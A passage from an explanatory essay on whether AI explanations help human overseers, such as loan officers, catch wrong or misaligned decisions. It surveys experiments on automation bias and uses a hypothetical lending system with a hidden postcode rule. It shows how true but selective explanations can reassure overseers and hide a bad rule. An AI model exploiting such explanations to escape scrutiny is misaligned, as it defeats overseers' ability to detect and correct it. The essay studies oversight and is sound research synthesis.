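where p is the normality of the cause on a scale from 0 to 1. Let q be the normality of the other cause. If the outcome needed both causes, necessity is 1 and sufficiency is q, so the strength is 1 − p(1 − q), which falls as the cause becomes more normal. If either would have been enough and both were present, necessity is 0 and sufficiency is 1, so the strength is simply p, which rises.

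Icard and colleagues predicted this second effect, and two experiments confirmed it. The model also predicts that the effect of one cause breaking a norm depends on whether the other cause breaks one too. *An interaction effect of norm violations on causal judgment* (Gill, Kominsky and colleagues, 2022) found robust evidence of this in studies with 1,000 and 3,000 people. But the theory is incomplete. In *Unifying inference and selection in singular causal explanation* (2025), 284 people had to both work out what had happened and explain it. They showed the usual patterns of selection, but their preferences among explanations differed from the predictions in important ways.

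We can apply the formula to the lending rule, using the proportions from before: half of applicants have a high income, half have low debt and 1% live in a favoured postcode.

| | Respectable cause | Strength | Improper cause | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colin (both needed) | Low income | 0.995 | Ordinary postcode | 0.505 |
| Ruth (either enough) | High income and low debt | 0.25 | Favoured postcode | 0.01 |

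Someone who understood the system perfectly and selected causes the way people usually do would mention income in both cases and leave out the postcode. If developers train a system to give natural-sounding explanations, those explanations may therefore hide a bad rule, even if no one intends this.

Knowing the bank's policy might change what the explainer mentions. If we treat the use of Colin's postcode as completely abnormal (p = 0), its strength rises to 1 and that of his low income falls to 0.5. The explainer would become even less likely to mention Ruth's postcode. But it isn't clear that the model applies here, because the norm violation lies in how the system uses postcodes, not in where applicants live.

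Kirfel and colleagues also tested what listeners infer from the choice of cause. Suppose Suzy had to pass both anatomy and physiology to get into medical school, and knew one subject well and the other badly. If she says, "I got into med school because I passed anatomy!", most of us would guess that anatomy was her weak subject. In the experiments, people who knew either how the causes combined or whether the cited cause was normal could infer the other.

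These inferences work only if the speaker selects causes as people do. The software in the previous section keeps or discards facts according to the order in which it tries them. Suppose its explanation for approving Ruth cites only her favoured postcode. An officer who knows that such postcodes are rare may assume that the approval also needed something ordinary, such as a decent income. But the postcode alone was enough, so the officer would underestimate the flaw even though the explanation mentioned it.

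### What readers infer from what is missing

The philosopher Paul Grice argued that people in conversation expect each other to be truthful, informative enough, relevant and clear. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) concludes from this that an explainer must choose carefully what to leave out, since explaining something obvious can suggest that the listener doesn't understand it. After Grice, Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson built a theory of communication on relevance alone, in which listeners presume that whatever a speaker tells them is worth the effort of processing. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, 2025) derives several recognised virtues of explanations from principles of conversation.

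If officers read an AI system's explanations in this way, they will treat whatever is missing as unimportant. "Approved because of high income and low debt" would suggest to them that nothing else mattered, although a sufficient reason can leave out other factors that did.

Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested whether people recognise what an explanation leaves open. They showed 200 people in the UK true explanations of simple models that predicted the risk of disease. Each person saw four kinds:

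- a ranking of how much the model relied on each medical measurement
- a chart of how the prediction changed with two of the measurements
- a counterfactual explanation
- the structure of the whole model.

For each explanation, participants judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer from the explanation". The explanation gave enough information to tell whether one statement was true, but not the other.

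When the explanation gave enough information to judge a statement, 85% of people answered correctly with the chart, 68% with the ranking, 53% with the counterfactual and 50% with the model's structure. They did much worse when it didn't. With the counterfactual, 39% recognised that they couldn't infer the answer, and significantly fewer did with each of the other explanations. Random guessing among the three answers would give 33%. People who misread the ranking or the model's structure were also more confident than those who recognised its limits.

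One of these open statements was that the two measurements on the chart were the most influential of all seven. Anyone who agreed had assumed that the five missing measurements mattered less, as the conversational theories predict. People may also have been reluctant to choose "cannot infer" because they expected a quiz question to have an answer. But *Explanation Navigator* (2026) describes similar behaviour when people chose to look for information themselves. When an explanation didn't contain the information they wanted, they rarely concluded that it was unavailable and instead made assumptions to work it out. For example, seven participants assumed that the facts in a counterfactual explanation were the most important ones for the original prediction.

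Xuan and colleagues only used explanations of correct predictions, so their study measures comprehension and not whether people detect wrong or misaligned decisions. However, the two kinds of explanation that people understood best, the chart and the ranking, were also the ones they over-interpreted most, so clear explanations may be worse at prompting people to look further. Xuan and colleagues doubt that listing limitations would solve the problem, because any one explanation leaves too much unspecified. They suggest combining explanations that fill each other's gaps, but did not test this.

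### How much is an explanation worth?

A different approach is to ask how much better an overseer's decisions could be with the explanation than without it. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, begin with an unknown state of the world s, such as whether the system's decision is bad, and a set of possible actions a. A payoff u(a, s) scores each action in each state. If the overseer receives some information V and makes the best possible use of it, the expected payoff is

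R(V) = E over v [ max over a of E[ u(a, s) | V = v ] ].

To calculate R(V), we find the highest expected payoff of any action given each thing the overseer might learn, then average those payoffs over all the possibilities. The value of the information is R(V) minus the highest expected payoff without it.

Suppose that 20 of 100 decisions are bad. A second review costs the bank 1 unit and corrects any bad decision, while a bad decision that goes through costs 10. Without further information, the officer should send everything for review, which costs 100, because accepting everything would cost 200. Suppose the explanations look suspicious for 25 decisions, of which 16 are bad. Reviewing those 25 costs 25, and the 4 bad decisions among the rest cost 40, for a total of 65. The explanations save the bank 35 units, or 0.35 per decision.

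In this example, the officer had nothing else to go on. Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation is worth nothing to an ideal reader who already has the case and the AI's decision:

R(case, decision, explanation) = R(case, decision).

The software computes the explanation from the case and the decision, so an ideal reasoner who had both could work out everything in it. Anyone who expects explanations to help therefore assumes that people reason less well than that.

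Guo and colleagues describe two ways an explanation might help. Some readers understand the case only roughly, perhaps because the file is long, and an explanation can help them if it is easier to use than the file. Others form the right beliefs but don't reliably choose the best action. An explanation that helps a hurried officer may therefore be worthless to one who has already studied the file.

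Guo and colleagues also reanalysed two experiments, both involving ordinary errors rather than misalignment, to measure how much explanations had helped people. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Highlighting the words that the AI model had relied on raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, but highlighting words at random raised it by 7, and the margins of error overlapped. Much of the benefit may therefore not have come from the explanation's content. In the other experiment, people judged whether product reviews were positive, and no form of explanation raised accuracy by more than about one point. Guo and colleagues point out that people were poor at spotting fake reviews unaided, which left more room for improvement. In the second task, the explanations offered little information that people's own judgements didn't already reflect.

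The proof that explanations add nothing relies on the ideal reader knowing how the system produces its explanations, which in practice means knowing its rule. An officer looking for misaligned decisions doesn't know the rule. Suppose the officer thinks the system is equally likely to follow the bank's intended rule, which counts only income and debt, or the rule that also favours certain postcodes. Ruth's file and her approval fit both rules, so even an ideal reader couldn't tell which one the system follows without more information.

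A minimal necessary reason would show the officer which rule the system follows. It would be income alone or debt alone under the intended rule, and would include the postcode under the other rule. A sufficient reason might not distinguish the two rules. Under the intended rule, it must be "high income and low debt". If the software is equally likely to report this or "favoured postcode" under the other rule, an officer who reads "high income and low debt" should raise the probability of the intended rule from one half to two thirds. A true explanation can therefore reassure even an ideal reader about a system that follows a bad rule. Guo and colleagues also apply their measure to a simulated audit, in which the unknown state is a fact about how a model was trained.

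### Can the overseer check the answer?

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer. They ask whether a person and an AI together outperform either one alone. Suppose an AI says that there is a path through a maze. A person who can't see the path has to trust the AI or solve the maze. If the AI draws the path, the person can trace it and quickly find any mistake. Tracing can confirm that the path works, but if it runs through a wall, there may still be another way out.

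The type of explanation matters less than what it lets someone check. When an AI recommends the closest of three exits, Fok and Weld expect that showing only the path to that exit would help little, but showing the shortest path to each exit should let people compare them. Likewise, a highlighted sentence from a trusted source can confirm where Einstein was born, but highlighted words in a film review can't confirm that the review is positive, because the rest of it may say the opposite.

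Fok and Weld classified 29 tasks from published experiments. In the five where the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, people working with the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. The same happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three, showing people the AI's answer and confidence without an explanation worked just as well. This fits the theory well, but Fok and Weld classified the tasks after the results were public. The five tasks, which included mazes and quiz questions, may also have differed from the rest in other ways.

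The theory predicts that explanations will do little to help a loan officer catch wrong decisions. If the system misread a digit in Jane's pension, an explanation that mentions the pension would let the officer check it against her records. But no explanation can let the officer verify whether she will repay. Fok and Weld imagine two identical loan applications that receive the same prediction, but one borrower repays and the other defaults. Judged by outcomes, the officer was right to accept the AI's advice in one case and wrong in the other, although nobody could have told the applications apart. Fok and Weld would rather judge people by whether they follow the AI when it is more likely to be right than they are.

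Guo and colleagues object that an explanation can be useful without revealing the answer. Knowing how often a system makes mistakes doesn't verify any particular decision, but it may prompt an officer to rely more on facts the system lacks. *Why Someone Asked "Why"* cites evidence that contrastive explanations can also teach people to make better decisions themselves, especially when the explanations address a likely misconception. Fok and Weld accept that people might learn from an AI that outperforms them, and that faithful explanations may help them understand its abilities over time. Their claim concerns single decisions, and they explicitly exclude auditing and debugging.

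That exclusion matters for misaligned decisions. Fok and Weld say one reason explanations fail is that an AI can be right for the wrong reason, which may lead a person to reject a correct answer. They count that rejection as a mistake, but an officer who discovers the postcode rule and rejects the AI's decision to refuse Colin has done what the bank would want. The explanation has revealed a bad rule without showing whether Colin would repay.

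Verification is still useful here, but the officer has to check how the system behaves rather than whether its answer is correct. A counterfactual explanation is easy to check. If the explanation is that Colin would have got the loan with a favoured postcode, the officer can resubmit the application with only the postcode changed. A sufficient reason is much harder to confirm, because it covers every possible case that shares the stated facts. Even after a hundred successful trials, a single counterexample could still refute it. However, a counterfactual that is easy to check may still be uninformative, since it may mention only Colin's income.

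## Why do people accept wrong decisions that come with an explanation?

Automation bias was a problem long before AI systems began to explain their decisions. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, found it in people who monitored automated equipment. An operator might miss a fault because no alarm had sounded, or follow an automated instruction that other instruments contradicted. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) connects people's uncritical use of AI advice with psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983).

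Explanations seemed likely to help people notice wrong decisions. If a system had misread a digit in Jane's pension, its stated reasons would look odd, and the loan officer would know to check again. The experiments below all tested this idea on wrong decisions, so they provide only indirect evidence about misaligned ones.

### More agreement, whether the AI was right or wrong

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out a weakness in earlier experiments that reported benefits from explanations. The AI in those experiments was more accurate than the people it advised, so anything that made people agree with it more would have raised their scores. Bansal's team instead chose questions on which the AI and unaided people did about equally well.

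More than 1,500 people took part. Some judged whether 50 reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, and the AI was right about 84% of them. Others answered 20 questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, on which the AI was right 65% of the time. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and how confident it was. Some people also saw one of three kinds of explanation:

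- **Top answer only.** For reviews, the screen highlighted the words that counted most towards the AI's answer. For LSAT questions, it gave a short argument for the answer.
- **Top two answers.** The screen also highlighted the words, or gave the argument, for the AI's second choice.
- **Adaptive.** The second choice received an explanation only when the AI's confidence was low.

On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time unaided, 89% when they saw only the AI's answer and confidence score, and 88% when they also saw an explanation of the top answer. No kind of explanation significantly improved accuracy over the answer and confidence score alone on any of the three tasks.

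These averages combine two opposite effects. For beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the top answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Explaining two answers made people less inclined to agree with the AI when its confidence was low, but for beer reviews it also helped less when the AI was right. The adaptive version was meant to combine the benefits of both. It explained two answers for seven of the AI's eight mistakes in each set of reviews, because the AI had low confidence in those seven, but people's accuracy still didn't rise significantly.

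Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about one, explaining its top answer raised people's accuracy by 5%. Unaided people got most of these reviews right, and Bansal and her co-authors suspect that participants saw the AI's obvious blunders and stopped relying on it. Participants learned after every question whether they had been right, which would have made the blunders easy to notice. Loan officers rarely get such feedback, since a borrower may take years to default and nobody finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

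The researchers also asked people how they had used the AI. In a sample of these accounts, 42% of people who had seen explanations mentioned using them, but only 5% mentioned using them to check the AI's reasoning, while 9% mentioned using them to read faster.

### Do people take explanations as a sign of competence?

People in these studies may have responded more to the presence of an explanation than to its content. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, suggest that people rarely study each explanation and instead form a general impression of the AI's competence. A system that gives reasons seems competent, so people follow it more readily. If so, better explanations won't help much unless something makes people think about them. Medical researchers have used "cognitive forcing functions" for this purpose, such as checklists and compulsory pauses before a diagnosis.

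Buçinca and her co-authors tested three forcing functions in an experiment with 199 people. Participants looked at a photograph of a meal, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested both, and explained its suggestion with a list of the ingredients it recognised and figures for how each replacement would change the meal. The AI was wrong a quarter of the time, always because it failed to recognise the ingredient that mattered, which participants could have noticed by comparing the list with the photograph.

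Some people saw the suggestion and explanation immediately. Others first had to click a button, wait 30 seconds, or make their own choice. The three forcing designs gave similar results, so the table combines them.

| | No AI | Explanation shown immediately | Forcing design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
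| Picked the AI's ingredient when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing people to think reduced overreliance, but they still did much worse on these questions than people who had no AI. Overall accuracy barely changed, which implies that people in the forcing designs were slightly less accurate when the AI was right (about 67%, compared with 72%). If we count every departure from the AI's choice as a rejection, these averages give a d′, which measures how well people tell wrong suggestions from right ones, of roughly 0.5 with forcing and 0.2 without. Forcing therefore seems to have made people better at telling the two apart, as well as more suspicious in general.

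People rated the forcing designs as more complex. Across all the designs, people who trusted the AI more or liked the system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong.

The benefits also depended on how much people enjoy effortful thinking, which psychologists call need for cognition. When the AI was wrong, forcing helped people who scored high and low on this trait about equally to pick the right ingredient. But only the high scorers became significantly better at the whole task, which included choosing a replacement. Their success rate rose from 2% to 11%, compared with 3% to 6% for the low scorers.

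This experiment shows only that making people think first can reduce overreliance when an explanation is available. It doesn't show that explanations caused the overreliance, because everyone who received an AI suggestion also received an explanation. People might have followed a suggestion without one just as often.

### Do people weigh the effort of checking?

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people accept an AI's answers without checking them because checking often isn't worth the effort. For example, when an AI answers a question about a passage of text, checking its explanation takes about as long as reading the passage and answering the question yourself. They predict that people will use an explanation to check the AI if it makes checking much easier than doing the task alone.

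In five studies, 731 people had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. The AI was right 80% of the time. Some people saw only the exit it suggested, while others also saw its route highlighted. When the AI was wrong, the highlighted route went through a wall.

The first study used easy, medium and hard mazes, which were grids of 10 by 10, 25 by 25 and 50 by 50 squares. When people weren't shown the route, they relied on wrong answers more in the medium mazes than in the easy ones. Showing the route made no notable difference in the easy or medium mazes, but it reduced overreliance in the hard ones, which took the most effort to solve alone. The researchers had expected it to help in the medium mazes too.

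Other studies in the series varied the explanation and the reward. Some people got the route as written directions ("left, up, right"), which they had to trace through the maze themselves. Overreliance fell further when the explanation was easier to check, and it also fell when people earned more money for correct answers. In the last study, people placed a higher monetary value on explanations that were easier to understand, and on explanations for harder mazes.

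These studies show that overreliance isn't inevitable, but every wrong answer in them came with a route that visibly broke the rules, so people could spot the error by checking the route. In most of the tasks that Fok and Weld classified, the explanation didn't allow this kind of check.

We can combine the two theories in a simple model. Suppose an overseer thinks that the AI's decision has a probability w of being wrong, that checking would reveal an error with probability r, and that missing one would cost L. Checking takes effort c. The overseer should check if

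w × r × L > c.

Highlighting the route through a maze reduces c, the effort of checking, and paying people for correct answers increases L, the loss from a missed error. But an explanation also reduces w, the chance people give to the decision being wrong, if they take it as a sign of competence. Suppose a loan officer thinks one decision in five is wrong, a check finds half of all errors, and a missed error causes a loss of 10 units. A check is then worth 0.2 × 0.5 × 10 = 1 unit, so the officer will make one that takes 0.8 units of effort. Suppose an explanation reduces the effort to 0.5 units but also persuades the officer that only one decision in twenty is wrong. The check is then worth only 0.25 units, so the officer no longer makes it, even though it has become easier.

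When a misaligned decision looks correct, as Ruth's approval does, w seems small from the start, so even an easy check may not seem worth doing.

### Explanations written by language models

Language models can write fluent explanations for almost any answer, including a wrong one. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested these and other kinds of explanation on 623 people without medical training. Each person judged whether 12 photographs of skin showed melanoma, a dangerous cancer, or a harmless mole. The AI was right about 10 of the 12. One group saw the AI's answer and confidence score. The other groups saw its answer with a heat map of the important areas, similar photographs, or an explanation written by a language model. The table shows how much each kind of help changed people's accuracy, in percentage points.

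| Shown with the AI's answer | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Language-model explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Forms of help that improved accuracy more when the AI was right also reduced it more when the AI was wrong. We would expect this if the explanations mainly made people follow the AI more often. Because the AI was usually right, the language model's explanations still produced the largest overall gain, 7.7 points compared with 4.8 for the confidence score. If people reacted the same way to a less accurate AI, the advantage would disappear once the AI was right less than about 58% of the time.

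The explanations rarely mentioned signs that weren't in the photographs. More often, they treated ambiguous signs as evidence for the AI's answer. For example, when the AI mistook an unusual but benign mole for melanoma, the explanation cited the fact that the mole's two halves did not match. A reader could see that the mole was somewhat uneven, but would need medical knowledge to judge how much that mattered. Confirming a stated fact may therefore reassure people without testing the AI's conclusion.

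Xu and colleagues also asked 153 primary care physicians to diagnose skin diseases from photographs, a harder task with hundreds of possible answers. Wrong AI answers barely affected the physicians' accuracy, whichever explanation they saw. However, without the AI they named the right disease first only 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy could not fall much further. On the same task, 320 medical students were more likely than the physicians to follow the AI, whether it was right or wrong, which is better evidence that expertise protects people. The physicians' accuracy improved by 17.7 points with explanations from the language model and by 25.8 points with the confidence score, but the difference between the two was not statistically significant.

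If fluent explanations work by persuasion, we might expect more persuasive ones to cause more overreliance. Marusich and her co-authors tested this with 320 people, who predicted whether students would pass a course or whether adults earned more than a certain income. A language model gave them a prediction, either alone or with an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Its predictions were right roughly 67% to 76% of the time, depending on the task and the style.

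People followed the AI significantly more often when they saw neutral explanations with its predictions than when they saw the predictions alone. Persuasive explanations had a similar but weaker effect, which fell just short of statistical significance. Extremely persuasive explanations didn't increase reliance further, perhaps because people found their exaggerated language unconvincing. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

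To find out why accuracy hadn't risen, Marusich and colleagues looked separately at right and wrong predictions. Much of the added reliance occurred when the AI was wrong. People who saw only the prediction were better at distinguishing good advice from bad. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis, so it is weaker evidence than their main results, but it suggests that even a plain account of the reasons can cause overreliance.

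### Separating the answer from its explanation

When people see an AI's answer and explanation together, it's hard to tell which one changed their minds. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) therefore revealed the two separately. Twenty-seven people solved puzzles by working out the missing panel of a visual pattern. They answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw either a written explanation or a heat map. They could change their answer at each stage, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

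| | Alone | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

In the study, people became more accurate after seeing the AI's answer, but their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation, which did not improve their accuracy further. This is a problem for oversight because people who feel sure have less reason to check or escalate a decision. The study was small, though. People had also already decided twice before seeing the explanation, so one that arrives with the answer might have a larger effect.

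Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with LSAT questions and got a much more favourable result. Eighty people, divided into four groups, each answered ten questions with help from an AI that was right about six of them. One group saw only the AI's answers. People who also saw explanations written by a language model agreed with the AI's right answers 89.2% of the time, compared with 62.5% for the answers-only group. When the AI was wrong, they found the correct answer 47.5% of the time, compared with 27.5%. Their overall accuracy was 72.5%, higher than the AI's 60%.

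This is hard to reconcile with the LSAT results from Bansal and colleagues, in which explanations lowered accuracy when the AI was wrong. One difference is who wrote the explanations. Bansal's team found no automated method that produced reasonable ones for these questions, so one of the researchers based them on a test-preparation book. When Cohen's team showed explanations from that earlier experiment to another of the four groups, accuracy was only 55.5%. LSAT questions also contain everything needed to answer them, so a careful reader can check each step of an argument against the text. In Cohen's visual puzzles, by contrast, people given written explanations recovered from the AI's errors least often, just 16.2% of the time, although the differences between groups weren't quite significant. But each group in Cohen's LSAT experiment had only 20 people, and the paper gives identical test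 statistics for accuracy and for recovery from errors, so one of them may be a misprint. It would take a larger experiment to establish that these explanations help people catch mistakes.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, found a more modest benefit. In it, 240 people judged whether used cars were reasonably priced. An AI that was right 75% of the time gave its overall verdict. Some people also saw a written explanation, and some saw the AI's separate verdicts, one based on the photographs and one on the technical details.

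Mishra and colleagues found that explanations raised the share of correct decisions by about three percentage points, mostly because people agreed more often with an AI that was usually right. People followed right advice 74.6% of the time with an explanation and 69.9% without one. They rejected wrong advice 37.7% of the time with an explanation and 40.0% without, a difference that chance could easily explain. There was no measurable improvement in people's ability to tell right advice from wrong (d′, calculated from these rates, is about 0.35 with an explanation and 0.27 without), but only a quarter of the advice was wrong, so the study could have missed a small improvement. Even the most successful group was right only 66.9% of the time, so its members would have done better by accepting all the advice.

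Showing the separate verdicts did clearer harm. People followed right advice more often, but the share of wrong advice they rejected fell from 41.9% to 35.8%. The researchers chose the cars so that the AI was equally accurate whether or not its two verdicts agreed. People still followed the AI more when they saw that the verdicts agreed, and did not become more cautious when they saw a disagreement. A loan officer might likewise treat two reasons for a refusal as independent confirmation, even if both came from the same flawed model.

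### What the AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a way that enables overseers to remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on the output, which the Act calls "automation bias". Overseers must also be able to interpret the output correctly, and to disregard or reverse it. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness generally count as high-risk, so these requirements would apply to the one at Jane's bank. They were originally due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest for systems of this kind.

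Making people aware of automation bias may help somewhat. Marusich and her co-authors cite research in which a permanent disclaimer tended to improve how people relied on language models. But the experiments that most clearly reduced overreliance changed what people had to do or how easily they could check the answer. Telling a bank's officers about automation bias, for example, doesn't stop the bank from showing them a persuasive explanation before they read the file.

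Seeing the AI's answer first seems to influence even experts. Xu's team found that more physicians deferred to the AI completely when its answer came first, meaning they were right only on cases where the AI was also right. The increase was largest, at 19 percentage points, among those who saw explanations from the language model. Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. A loan officer could likewise reach a decision before seeing the AI's, but the bank would lose much of the time it had hoped to save.

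## Do sufficient reasons help people reject wrong decisions, and should they be short?

A sufficient reason lists facts that were enough to settle the decision. It seems well suited to catching mistakes in those facts, and a shorter list should take less time to check. If the system refused Jane a loan because her pension fell below a set limit, the loan officer could compare that figure with her records. However, the mistake may lie in something the list leaves out. If the system overlooked Jane's savings, an officer who checked only her pension would miss the error.

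Few experiments have tested this. According to Cau (2025), most studies of AI decision support have used feature-based explanations, such as highlighted words, and few have examined rule-based ones. The evidence below concerns wrong decisions, apart from two examples of systems that followed bad rules. Some of it doesn't test whether people detect errors.

### Highlighting everything or only enough

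Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020) ran the closest thing to a direct test in *Feature-Based Explanations Don’t Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*. They showed 480 people 48 comments each from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Because opinions on toxicity differ, 54 other people had already rated each comment. Participants had to guess what share of those raters had found it toxic: under a quarter, a quarter to a half, a half to three quarters, or more. They earned a small bonus for each right answer.

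Some people also saw an AI model's predictions. The researchers deliberately selected many comments that the model got wrong, so it was right only 37.5% of the time, while people without any help were right 54.4% of the time. To raise people's scores, explanations therefore had to show them which predictions to reject, because just agreeing with the model more often wouldn't help.

The explanations were highlights on the text of the comment, in three versions:

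- **Full** highlights covered every passage that the model treated as toxic.
- **Partial** highlights covered only one passage, the one from which the model could predict most accurately on its own. Carton and colleagues included this version to test whether an explanation needs only sufficient information.
- **Keyword** highlights marked single words that a much simpler model associated with toxicity, whether or not the main model had relied on them.

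The table gives the results for the six groups of 80 people.

| Shown with the comment | Right | Rated too low | Rated too high | Agreed with the model | Seconds per comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54.4% | 27.6% | 17.9% | 43.2% | 10.2 |
| Full highlights, no prediction | 51.4% | 35.3% | 13.3% | 43.6% | 9.8 |
| Prediction alone | 52.5% | 31.5% | 16.0% | 53.5% | 11.9 |
| Prediction and full highlights | 52.4% | 33.7% | 13.9% | 53.3% | 10.0 |
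| Prediction and partial highlights | 52.6% | 35.7% | 11.6% | 51.9% | 10.7 |
| Prediction and keyword highlights | 51.8% | 34.6% | 13.5% | 53.1% | 9.9 |

Once people could see the model's prediction, no kind of highlighting measurably changed their accuracy. Seeing the prediction raised their agreement with the model by about ten percentage points, even though the model was usually wrong. They agreed with 53.5% of its predictions, so even if they accepted every right one, they must also have accepted at least a quarter of the wrong ones. Highlights didn't significantly reduce this agreement. Their only clear benefit was to remove the extra time people otherwise spent comparing the prediction with their own opinion.

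Highlights did change the kinds of mistakes people made. When highlights appeared without a prediction, people underrated toxicity more often (35.3% of the time, up from 27.6%) and overrated it less often (13.3%, down from 17.9%). Carton and colleagues suspect that people paid less attention to the words that weren't highlighted, some of which were also toxic. When the prediction was also visible, people with highlights tended to agree less with predictions that a comment was toxic, but more with predictions that it wasn't, for which there was little or nothing to highlight. They were more willing to challenge the evidence they saw than to question a lack of it, which is a problem for moderators who need to find abuse the model has missed.

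### Why this is a weak test of short explanations

The model classified about half of the comments as non-toxic and highlighted little or nothing in them in any of the three versions, so people in different groups saw almost the same screen for those comments. Even on the other comments, full and partial highlights would have been identical whenever the model had found only one toxic passage.

This could easily have hidden a real difference. Suppose partial highlights raised accuracy by five points on the comments that had highlights. Averaged over all comments, the gain would be about 2.5 points, but Carton and colleagues designed the study to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of five. They acknowledge that a proper comparison may need comments chosen so that the versions differ.

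The partial highlights also didn't meet the formal definition of a sufficient reason. The software picked the passage that gave the most accurate prediction on its own, but didn't check whether that passage guaranteed the model's decision.

When the model classifies a comment as harmless, a short sufficient reason may not exist. If one abusive passage is enough to make a comment toxic, that passage is a sufficient reason for calling it toxic. A sufficient reason for calling a comment harmless would have to cover the whole text, because any part left out could contain abuse. Similarly, the system offers Colin two routes to a loan, so a sufficient reason for refusing him has to show that he qualifies for neither. Sufficient reasons are therefore likely to be longest, and least helpful in directing attention, when an overseer is looking for something the system failed to notice.

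### Explaining what a comment implies

Highlights can only point to words on the screen, which doesn't help much if the reader has read them and missed their meaning. *BIASX* (Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues, 2023) tested explanations that state the implied meaning. In one example, a post tells somebody to get "one of the boys" to carry something because it is too heavy. The explanation is that the post targets women and implies that they are physically weak.

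The study asked 454 people to act as content moderators. They judged the same 30 social media posts, choosing one of four actions that ranged from allowing the post to blocking it for everyone. Ten of the posts were easy, ten were subtly toxic, and ten looked toxic but were harmless, for instance because they contained swearing but no prejudice. One group saw no explanations, and another saw only the name of the targeted group. The other two groups saw full explanations, written either by the language model GPT-3.5 or by two of the researchers. The table shows how often people chose the right action.

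| Explanation | All posts | Subtly toxic | Harmless but toxic-looking | Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.8% | 44.1% | 56.0% | 85.4% |
| Targeted group only | 61.7% | 45.9% | 57.7% | 81.5% |
| Written by a language model | 61.8% | 46.5% | 53.9% | 85.1% |
| Written by experts | 66.5% | 51.3% | 63.7% | 84.4% |

The experts' explanations helped with both kinds of difficult post. The language model's explanations helped slightly with the subtly toxic posts but made no difference overall, largely because some were wrong. Only six of its ten explanations for the subtly toxic posts were correct. One of these posts joked that in Alabama, a dating site and a family-history site are the same website. The model described this as a joke about two unrelated websites, and only 39.8% of people who read that explanation recognised the post as toxic, compared with 55.4% of those who saw no explanation.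 Participants didn't seem to notice the difference in quality, as 77% of those who read the model's explanations said they had become more aware of subtle stereotypes, compared with 78% of those who read the experts'.

The moderators in this study never saw an AI decision that they could overrule, so the results don't show that written explanations help people catch errors and highlights don't. Each explanation also came close to giving the answer, since a post that "implies women are physically weak" plainly calls for some action. The experts' explanations were always correct, so people could improve by following them, whereas Carton and colleagues used a model that was wrong more often than right. The Alabama joke is more relevant to oversight, because its explanation pointed to the wrong answer and many people followed it.

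The group that saw only the name of the target, which was one or two words long, provides some evidence about length. They took about four seconds longer per post than people with no explanation, almost as much extra time as people with full explanations. More of them also found the task mentally demanding (56%, compared with 41% of those with full explanations). Reading a word or two doesn't take four seconds, so Zhang and colleagues attribute the delay to extra thinking, which did not make people more accurate.

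### If-then rules

The experiments on toxicity only approximated sufficient reasons. Anchors, the explanation tool mentioned earlier, comes closer to the formal idea. It produces if-then rules such as "if this person has never married and has no capital gains or losses, the model predicts an income of $50,000 or less" (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018, *Anchors*). The tool searches for a rule under which at least 95% of altered cases would receive the same decision. Such a rule is a probabilistic sufficient reason. If several rules pass, the tool selects the one with the greatest coverage, which is the share of cases a rule applies to. Short rules usually have greater coverage, because each added condition excludes some cases.

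Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether these rules help people predict what a model will do. They showed 26 students with some training in machine learning a model's decisions, along with either rules from Anchors or explanations from LIME, an older tool that gives each feature a positive or negative weight. The students then predicted the model's decisions on new cases, and could answer "I don't know" if they weren't confident. The table shows the results for a model that predicted people's income, after the students had seen one explanation.

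| | No explanation | LIME | Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases in which students made a prediction | 80% | 89% | 43% |
| Predictions that were right | 55% | 68% | 100% |
| Seconds per prediction | 30 | 29 | 13 |

Students correctly predicted approximately 44% of all cases with no explanation, 61% with LIME and 43% with Anchors (the product of the first two rows). The Anchors rules didn't help students predict more of the model's decisions, but mainly helped them recognize when they didn't know enough to make a prediction. Students who saw the LIME weights often guessed wrongly in such cases. This is an advantage of the rules, because overseers who overestimate how well they understand a system may trust it in cases they haven't thought about. Of the 26 students, 21 also preferred the rules.

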